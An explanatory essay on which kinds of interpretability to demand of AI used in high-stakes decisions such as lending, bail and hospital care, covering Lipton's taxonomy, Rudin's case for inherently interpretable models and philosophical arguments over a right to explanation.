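# Which kinds of interpretability to demand of AI in high-stakes decisions, and which are technically possible

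## What it can mean to understand an automated decision

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an automated system reaches its outputs. The term comes from machine learning, in which a program uses past examples to derive a rule, called a model, for making predictions. Lenders use models to estimate whether applicants will repay, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be dangerous if released on bail, hospitals to suggest diagnoses, and employers to rank candidates. These decisions are high-stakes because they seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income, home or legal position. Many of the models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output, either because they are too complex or because their owners keep them secret. This has led to widespread calls for systems that are "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent".

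People often mean different things by "explainability" and "interpretability". In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no common definition of explainability among financial authorities. US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD wants the people affected to understand how the outcome came about. A bank could meet the US definition with a technical file that no customer would ever read. Specialists also confuse the terms. The chapter *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) put "explainability" at the top of a much-cited taxonomy where the original has "interpretability", and a note added after publication acknowledges the mistake.

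### A refused loan

A small example helps distinguish the meanings. A lender scores each application by adding points. Two or more late payments in the past year add 2 points, debt payments above 40 per cent of income add 2, and less than two years in the current job adds 1. The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more. One applicant has two late payments in the past year, spends 42 per cent of her income on debt payments and has held her job for five years. She scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, so the lender refuses her.

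Real credit scoring can work much like this. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whose essay supplies the taxonomy just mentioned, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression. This method weights each feature (an item of information the model uses, such as the number of late payments) and adds up the results. FICO gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

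*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from explanations that people extract after the model is built. It divides transparency into three kinds.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The loan card easily qualifies, since the applicant can redo the sum by hand. She can also check all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no items and find that the lender refuses everyone with at least two of the three marks against them and accepts everyone else. By considering the whole card in this way, she can see that a short time in the job affects decisions as much as late payments do, even though it carries half as many points. She could not see this from the individual point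 values alone.

A model is decomposable if a person can state the meaning of each input, number and calculation. "Two points for debt above 40 per cent of income" meets this test. If the lender replaced late payments with "behavioural index 17", bought from a data broker, the applicant could still do the arithmetic but would not know what she was adding up. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the three kinds as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, but this example suggests that it is safer to check for each separately. Even a part with a plain label can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

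Transparency of the training algorithm concerns where the numbers came from. The card doesn't show why the points are 2, 2 and 1. A credit committee may have picked them, or a computer may have fitted them to records of past loans. If a computer fitted them, this kind of transparency means understanding the fitting procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will always settle on a single solution. Mathematicians can prove this for linear models, which are weighted sums. Lipton found no such guarantee for modern neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units, each combining numbers from the units before it. This kind of transparency matters a great deal to an engineer who must retrain a model every month, but it does little for the applicant.

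How interpretable a model is depends on its size and on whether its inputs mean anything, and the model family is a poor guide to either. Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. He argues that a large enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and a full tree only ten questions deep contains 1,023 of them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that a rule system with too many rules is not simulatable, while a network with a single unit is. The loan card is such a network. Its one unit multiplies three inputs by 2, 2 and 1, adds the results, and signals a refusal when the total reaches 3.

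Suppose the lender replaces the card with a black box that uses several hundred features, and buys a second program to explain decisions after the fact. The refusal letter now gives "too many late payments" as the reason. That reason might come from a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output; a counterfactual explanation, which states what small change would have altered the decision; or a comparison with similar past applicants. These methods are attractive because nobody has to follow the black box itself. But the reason may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the black box computed. The applicant can no longer check it, whereas the card's arithmetic would have immediately exposed a letter that falsely blamed her time in the job. Lipton wrote in 2016 that it was still an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct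 and "not merely appeasing". In a later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he added that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

Lipton points out that human decision-makers have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through a loan officer's brain. The officer can explain a decision afterwards, but the process that produces the explanation may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. Lipton cites college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Requiring strict transparency of a model therefore sets a higher standard than officials have ever met. Still, the fact that people have had to accept such explanations from officials does not make them good enough when they come from a machine, and the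 admissions example suggests that people accepted them too easily.

### Three reasons a model can be opaque

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity and scale of machine learning. Each needs a different remedy, and the loan card can illustrate the first two.

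Suppose the lender keeps the card secret. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve one measure of debt simply by asking for higher credit limits, which may not change their ability to repay, and a lender may reasonably fear more of this if it publishes its rules. Still, secrecy is a choice, and a legal duty to disclose would end it. Now suppose the lender publishes the card as a line of computer code. A programmer can read it easily, but the applicant needs a plain-language version or an expert's help. Neither disclosure nor this kind of help removes the obstacle of complexity. If the lender published every number in its black box of several hundred features and gave the applicant the best expert in the country, the two of them might still be unable to say how the model got from her file to a refusal.

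The distinction has some practical importance, because an institution can claim that its system is too complex to explain when the real obstacle is secrecy. A lender that uses a three-line scorecard can't credibly make that claim.

### One decision, the whole model, and the institution

Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes local from global interpretability. Local understanding covers one output or a small group of them. The applicant has it when she knows that her late payments and her debt ratio each counted 2 points against her, and that without either she would have scored 2 and got the loan. Global understanding covers the model's behaviour for everyone. A model can be understandable locally but not globally. A tree of 1,023 questions is too large to hold in mind, but any one applicant's path through it is only ten questions long.

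However, local understanding can miss patterns of discrimination. If the lender quietly added a point for applicants born abroad, a native-born applicant would not see this in the reasons for her own decision, and a foreign-born applicant would learn only about her own case. To see the pattern, somebody has to look at the whole rule or at many decisions together.

Even a full global understanding of a model doesn't cover errors in its inputs or how people chose and use it. Suppose the credit bureau recorded one of the applicant's two late payments by mistake. Her true score is then 2 and the lender should have accepted her, but studying the card would not reveal this. Nor does the card show who chose 40 per cent as the limit, whether anyone tested it, or whether an officer may overrule it. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for questions about the model and "transparency" for questions about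 how people design, test and govern the system, whereas Lipton uses "transparency" for the model's own mechanism. Mittelstadt adds "traceability" for the records that make later investigation possible. He also reports six kinds of explanation listed by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, most of which are about the institution: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, what data went into it, and the steps taken on fairness, on safety and performance, and on social impact.

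How an organisation uses an AI tool can determine which questions about a decision can be answered, even when the model stays the same. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a Swedish municipality that was considering a tool that interviews job candidates by chat, then scores and ranks them. They interviewed staff and the vendor, drew up the questions that each party could legitimately ask, and modelled three ways of fitting the tool into the hiring process. If the tool only takes in applications and screens out people who lack a mandatory requirement, a recruiter can still establish whether any remaining candidate meets the criteria. If its ranking also decides who gets an interview, nobody looks at the candidates below the cutoff, so the recruiter can't establish whether they meet the criteria.

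These are forecasts from a model of the process, since the municipality had not yet installed the tool. The study's findings about the existing, human process are more certain. Recruiters and managers chose their shortlists in informal meetings and left only personal notes and rough scores, so an appeals assessor could not have established from the records whether they had followed the procedure. The researchers judged that using the tool's scores in those meetings would let an assessor partly answer that question for the first time. But the vendor sent a minority of interviews to outsourced human scorers, and the results did not show which ones.

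### Who asks, and what for

The word "interpretable" leaves open the question in the title of Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), *Interpretable to Whom?* The table lists the main answers for the refused loan.

| Who asks | For what purpose | What would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | To do better next time, or to overturn this decision | The items that counted against her, their recorded values, and a way to dispute them |
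| Front-line official | To enter data correctly, spot a doubtful result and inform the applicant | What each field means, where the limit lies, how often the score is wrong |
| Judge or appeals body | To rule on whether this refusal was lawful | The data and rule in force that day, and a record of who decided |
| Auditor or regulator | To find errors or discrimination across many cases | The whole rule, test results, and outcomes for different groups |
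| Engineer | To repair or improve the model | The training data, the fitting procedure, and the effect of each feature |
| Public | To judge whether lenders should use such a system at all | Its purpose, its error rate, and who answers for it |

A person affected by a decision may have either of two easily confused purposes. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result, and contestation means arguing that the decision was wrong. Tomsett and colleagues describe a loan applicant who wants to know how to change her behaviour to get a lower risk score, and a defendant refused bail who wants to challenge the decision, perhaps as discriminatory. Advice to pay down debt can help with recourse but is useless to someone whose file contains a mistake. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted by Brännström and colleagues, writes that "the substance of other underlying legal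 rights often determines transparency's substance". A right to correct errors requires seeing the data, and a right against discrimination requires knowing the factors used in the decision.

Several of these people do not need to look inside the model. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) gives his own example of a loan system, in which the bank teller must know the format for a date of birth and the back-office employee must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. Applicants and examiners mostly want to know why the system behaves as it does, and Zednik takes this to be a question about what its numbers represent in the world. For the loan card, that would include whether people with late payments default more often. Repayment records are needed to answer that, because an engineer's diagram of the model would not show it.

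A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they want from the system. For example, a refused applicant may be a statistician, and a judge may never have studied probability.

In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of health professionals, patients, carers, students and other staff at Geneva University Hospitals to sort possible safeguards by importance. The ability to request human review of an automated decision came first, with 84 per cent calling it essential. An explanation of the determining factors, documentation of the training data and a statement of the model's confidence each got 68 per cent. The panel's requirements changed little after a 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and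 cannot do. The sessions drew between 20 and 29 volunteers at one hospital, so the percentages are weak evidence about patients or doctors in general, but they suggest that people can want human review of a decision more than an explanation of it.

### Five views of what to require

Lipton advises that any claim about interpretability should state a specific definition of it. A demand for interpretability should do the same. There are five competing views on what society should require.

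Some researchers hold that institutions should make high-stakes decisions only with models that people can follow, such as short rule lists or additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. Others hold that the institution owes the people affected an explanation they can understand and use, whatever model it uses. Advocates of testing answer that proof of accuracy, safety and fairness protects people better than any account of how a system works. A fourth group, drawing on administrative law, holds that the institution must justify the decision, keep records and offer a real chance to overturn it. Researchers in technical interpretability, who study the internal parts of neural networks, hold that society needs scientific knowledge of how these systems compute their outputs before it can safely rely on them.

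## The case for using only models that people can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of the strictest of these views. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she objects to the common practice of building a black box and then adding a second program to explain it. She wants institutions to use inherently interpretable models instead. Developers constrain these models to keep them easy to follow, so each model serves as its own explanation. The right constraints depend on the field. For tables of meaningful features, such as loan files, they usually limit the model to a few rules or features.

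Her view came partly from work on New York City's power grid, where she tried to predict failures from messy records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1 per cent. But the grid's engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

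Rudin's central argument is against "explanations", by which she means second, simpler models that imitate a black box. If an imitation matched the black box in every case, the institution could use it instead of the black box. If it does not match, it is wrong about some people. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody who receives an explanation can tell whether theirs is wrong.

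An imitation that reproduces every output of a model can still misrepresent how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so an imitation could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that does not use it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Outsiders cannot determine whether it does, because the formula is secret.

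The dilemma applies only to explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. A lender can tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, and can confirm this by running the black box again with that change. Rudin replies that such statements are not enough, because one applicant may find it easier to pay off debt and another to earn more, and the lender doesn't know which. This is a fair complaint about how useful the statement is, but it does not make the statement false.

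Rudin next argues that people can much more easily combine a model's output with facts outside the database when they can follow the model. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and many may not know this. Suppose a loan officer using the card from the previous section learns that the applicant's late payments date from a month in hospital. The officer can see from the card that the lender would have accepted the applicant without them. A black box would give the officer only a total, with no way to work out how much the new fact should change it.

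Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. Rudin puts the number of inputs to COMPAS at more than 130, though *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says more cautiously that COMPAS "could require" over 130. Suppose, for illustration, that clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, independently of each other. The chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for a form with three entries. Many of these errors would not change the decision. Still, a defendant can check three entries and redo the calculation herself, and she can do neither with a secret formula.

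### The proposed rule

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to show that no such model exists before selling a black box. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least force companies to try those methods.

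Even the stronger version permits a black box that is truly more accurate, and it leaves regulators to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as equal. Rudin admits that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. But she wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, and she has not softened her position since. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her keynote to an analytics conference, reports her telling policymakers that black boxes should not be the default where outcomes are uncertain and interpretable models perform as well. A later section covers benchmark results on how often they do.

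### Rule lists and trees

The rule would be of little use if nobody could find good simple models. Older programs built decision trees greedily, choosing the question that looked best at each step and never revising earlier choices. Rudin says these programs might use 200 conditions where 5 would do just as well. Newer programs search for the model that best meets an explicit objective.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did this for rule lists, which are chains of if-then statements. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of:

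share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ sets the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it removes errors on at least 1 per cent of the cases. On records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
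2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. The list uses age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS may also use a person's social and economic circumstances. The list is free and anyone can read it, whereas COMPAS comes with a software licence. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Experts designed it by hand, and she judges from its documentation that it is a black box only because it is secret.

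The list is readable but may still be unfair. Its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with clean records. Many people would object to jailing anyone on that basis, and they can do so only because they can see the rule. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such lists to make policy, since the lists don't capture causes or account for the different harms of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone.

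CORELS can also prove that no better list exists without examining every list. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far misclassifies 32 per cent of cases with three rules, so it scores 0.35. The program then finds that two particular opening rules misclassify 34 per cent of all cases by themselves. Later rules apply only to cases the opening rules do not cover, so they cannot correct these mistakes. Every list with this opening must therefore score at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, and the program can discard them all at once. Once it has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found is optimal. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and completed the proof within about ten minutes.

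This matters for Rudin's proposed rule because a regulator could check a vendor's claim that no short list does well. But the proof covers only performance on the training data, for one value of λ and one set of candidate rules, and results on new cases may differ.

Decision trees have a similar objective, with a penalty for each leaf (an end point where the tree gives its answer). The search is much harder. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 billion billion trees of depth four.

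### Scoring systems

The loan card, with its whole-number points, is a scoring system, a kind of model much older than machine learning. Rudin mentions one from 1928 that predicted parole violations and gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems. Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box* describes a newer one from Rudin's team, 2HELPS2B, which hospitals use to predict seizures after a stroke or brain injury.

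Fitting an ordinary weighted sum and rounding the weights to whole numbers tends to make a poor card. If several features have weights of 0.4, for example, rounding removes them all, although together they may matter a great deal. RiskSLIM instead searches for whole-number points directly, between −10 and 10 for each feature, and minimises prediction error plus a penalty for every feature whose points are not zero. Rudin recalls a collaborator who spent months trying to build a card by hand, adding features and rounding, before the program helped him.

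### Additive models, and what one of them got wrong about asthma

Points are crude for a feature like age, where risk may stay flat for decades and then climb. A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, x₁ is the first feature (say, age), and f₁ is a curve that shows how much each age contributes to the score. In a risk model, the score is usually the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

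Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using 46 features of 14,199 patients. They also added ten terms for pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. A doctor can check the model one graph at a time. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. It also jumps slightly at 67, and the researchers wondered whether retirement or a change of insurance was responsible. The heart-rate curve looked so odd that they went back to the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because somebody had entered every normal rate as zero.

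In the mid-1990s, researchers tested several methods on pneumonia data to identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a system based on readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

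The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women if they had also received extra care. They chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that they could read and correct. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in their additive model, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor can repair the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it.

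This is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal errors that accuracy scores miss, since the pattern improved predictions on the hospital's own records. But reading the model worked here because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, and it is less likely to catch a mistake that looks plausible. Whether the pattern is a mistake also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive.

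### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict about as well as the best one, to explain why simple models sometimes match complex ones. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the set as every model whose objective is within a small tolerance of the optimum, typically equivalent to losing 1 to 3 per cent in accuracy.

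Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates an argument about noisy outcomes that she developed with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one later loses her job, and no model can tell them apart in advance. When outcomes are noisy in this way, a complex model tends to fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. Developers therefore restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these turn out to be about equally good.

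The rest of the argument represents every possible model as a point, with models that behave alike close together. If the good models fill a wide enough region, it probably contains a simple one, because complicated functions often have simpler functions close to them. Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin replies that his idea of a simple model was too narrow, because he was thinking of linear models and the greedy decision trees of 1984. She counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, including additive models and optimised trees.

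The conclusion is only probable, and it requires enough noise and a simple class of models that can approximate the complex ones well. Someone also still has to find the simple model. Heile and colleagues cite estimates that even a large Rashomon set makes up only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all the models considered. Their program, PRAXIS, recovers almost all the good small decision trees for a dataset, in time that grows with the number of good trees rather than the number of possible ones.

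In her 2026 keynote, INFORMS reports, Rudin proposed that software should return all the good models and let institutions pick one that meets their other requirements, such as fairness. This approach carries a privacy risk. Hsu and colleagues found that a single small tree reveals little about the people in the training data, but an attacker can reconstruct more of that data with each additional model an institution discloses.

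If many models are equally accurate but disagree about individuals, one might refuse a loan applicant whom another would accept. Her refusal then depends partly on which model the lender happened to choose. A readable model does not remove this arbitrariness, although seeing the alternatives would give her a basis for contesting the refusal.

### Commercial incentives

The biggest practical obstacle may be that nobody can make much money from a three-rule list. Rudin sees no way around this except through policy. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could do the calculation themselves. The company also isn't harmed by mistakes, unlike a prisoner held too long because of a typing error. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. In a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she repeated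 that interpretable models are harder to sell and predicted that some vendors will keep using black boxes to hide their technology.

Companies also argue that secrecy prevents people from gaming the system. Rudin answers that if a score measures the right things, people can raise it only by actually improving. That is a good goal for designers, but it is hard to meet in practice. For example, borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay.

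Good simple models also take more work to build. Someone has to choose the constraints, clean the data and solve a difficult search problem, and many organisations have no staff trained to do this. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worth it to avoid a flawed decision. She is probably right about bail, but a small lender may disagree.

### Correlated features and very large models

Additive models are harder to interpret than their graphs suggest. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated artificial data so that they knew which features directly affected the outcome. A model using the right three features had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced one of these with a different, closely related feature, the error rose only to 0.539, but the graphs now led to a different interpretation. In the extreme case of two identical features,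 a model can attribute their whole effect to either one and fit the data equally well.

The curves still correctly describe what the model computes, so this does not undermine Rudin's claim that such models are faithful, but it limits what a reader can conclude about the world. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that her debt ratio lowered her score, but the curve is weak evidence that debt causes people to default. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning, and note that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the other curves. This also complicates repairs, because if a developer removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, a related feature such as wheezing might take over part of asthma's effect.

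A sum of separate curves also misses interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Terms for pairs of features can capture these, but then no single graph shows the whole effect of a feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a feature can have several curves and a simple condition selects one. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off.

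A model can also have a form that people can understand but be too big for them to follow as a whole. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They call it surprisingly intelligible because fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. But nobody can keep the graphs of all 4,000 terms in mind, and their paper shows only the top six terms for each of three patients. By the definitions in the previous section, the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

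Rudin accepts some models that are long as a whole but can give a short reason for each decision. A lender might have hundreds of separate rules for refusing a loan, each a short combination of conditions, and a refused applicant would need to see only one that applied to her. That would serve the applicant well, but an auditor looking for discrimination would still have to read the whole list.

### Images and text

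All these methods need features that mean something on their own, and a single pixel doesn't. A model that used only five pixels of an X-ray would be small but no easier to understand. Noise also matters much less with images, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. The argument from noisy outcomes therefore does not apply, and Rudin agrees that very complex neural networks dominate both vision and language.

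For images, Rudin's group builds neural networks that work by comparison, including one that identifies birds. During training, it picks out typical parts of known birds, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble these examples and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. These comparisons are the model's actual computation, so they faithfully explain its answer. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, and a person can't follow that step. Rudin and colleagues distinguish between fully and partially interpretable models, and this one seems to be partially interpretable.

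Even a partial understanding of a black box can be valuable. INFORMS reports that Rudin's team studied a black box that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. The team then built a much simpler model based on these differences, which performed nearly as well and showed doctors where to look. Under Rudin's own rule, a hospital could still keep the black box if the difference in accuracy were large enough to matter.

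Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check the result, as when a doctor corrects software's outline of an organ on a scan. She said in August 2026 that researchers currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

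## The case that the person affected is owed an explanation

Rudin's rule still allows some black boxes, and a readable model doesn't help a refused applicant if the lender never shows it to her. Defenders of a right to explanation therefore hold that the institution owes the person affected an account of the decision that she can understand and use, whatever kind of model it runs.

### Informed self-advocacy

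Many later writers build on or attack the argument in the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of her examples is IMPACT, a secret and complex model that Washington, D.C., introduced to identify weak teachers. Teachers whom the city fired could find nobody to tell them why. She compares such cases to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge.

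Josef K. cannot obey rules he doesn't know, and he cannot show that officials misapplied them. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. Planning depends on correction, because it makes little sense to spend two years building up a credit record if a clerk's mistake could undo the work without the borrower ever finding out.

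Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. An important interest justifies such a limit only if the limit protects it better than the alternatives would and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably refuse to bear. She confines the right to explanation to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private firms that control things people need.

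Critics reply that evidence of wrongdoing is enough, and Vredenburgh tests this on a real case. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence, although no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. She needs to know the reason for the rule before she can challenge it. This is a good reply, though Behm's case supports free legal help, which Vredenburgh also asks for, at least as strongly as it supports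 explanation.

She keeps the cost down by asking only for the general rules and for free experts, much like caseworkers, who help people use them. Australia's automated system for recovering welfare overpayments shows how much knowing a general rule can help. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they rightly claimed benefits. Once public campaigns had made the method known, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own file.

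On this view, people need to know a rule and the main reasons for it before they can challenge it. Planning requires knowing the rule and some facts about what generally causes the outcome it is meant to select for, such as which habits help borrowers repay. An institution can provide this information without describing the model's calculations. Vredenburgh would even let it make decisions with a complex algorithm and explain them with simpler rules that are only approximately true.

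Rudin's objection to inexact imitations of a black box applies here. Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. Where a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the right she defends forbids opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. Where an institution hands out benefits such as jobs, a rougher explanation may be enough, provided it serves all the candidates equally well. She discusses credit as an entitlement, so for lenders this right may be nearly as strict as Rudin's rule.

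### An account owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects and choices when they cannot shape yours in return. Software concentrates this power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

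Lazar argues that even well-meant power of this kind threatens equality and self-government. Besides pursuing good ends, those who hold it must therefore follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, and citizens must be able to check that they do. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, he cannot show that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

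Lazar's test is whether a reasonably competent citizen could establish that an institution is using its power properly. The institution must be able to explain any decision on request, but it does not have to explain every decision unprompted. It should be able to show which rules it applied, what data it used, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised the system. Lazar thinks institutions can already do this for black boxes, since none of it requires a technical account of how the model works. If publishing the rules would let people game them, the institution can explain them to elected representatives in private.

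The argument is strong for courts and welfare agencies, but weaker for a small lender with many competitors, which hardly governs anyone. The argument may also leave a refused applicant with very little, because a lender could give a regulator a full account and send her only a form letter. Lazar accepts that someone who receives a justified decision often has no valid complaint of her own, even if the institution reached it improperly, and he thinks the wrong is mainly to the public.

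### Respect and public reason

Other arguments appeal to respect. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) collects several, which share the idea that a procedure can wrong people by giving them no voice in it, even when it reaches the right answer. For example, a doctor who cannot say why she recommends a treatment leaves her patient unable to weigh it against his own priorities. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) argues from informed consent. People hand over their data before anyone knows all the uses a company will find for it, so their consent rests partly on trust, and the company owes them an explanation afterwards.

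Respect matters, but it does not determine what the institution must provide. A hearing with someone who can change the decision may show more respect than a list of features. The panel at the Geneva hospitals ranked human review above explanation.

The tradition of public reason, associated with John Rawls, requires those who exercise political power to justify it in terms that everyone subject to it could reasonably accept. Reuben Binns has applied this idea to algorithms. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that this approach treats citizens as an audience for justifications, when they should be able to dispute the standards themselves and hold officials to account. It is also hard to derive an individual right to an explanation from public reason, because an agency could defend its whole system with good public reasons and never tell a particular claimant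 what counted against her.

### The case against a general right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) examine three versions of the right, which would entitle people to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, an explanation based on public reason, or a higher-level explanation of an entire system. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way of getting what its defenders want.

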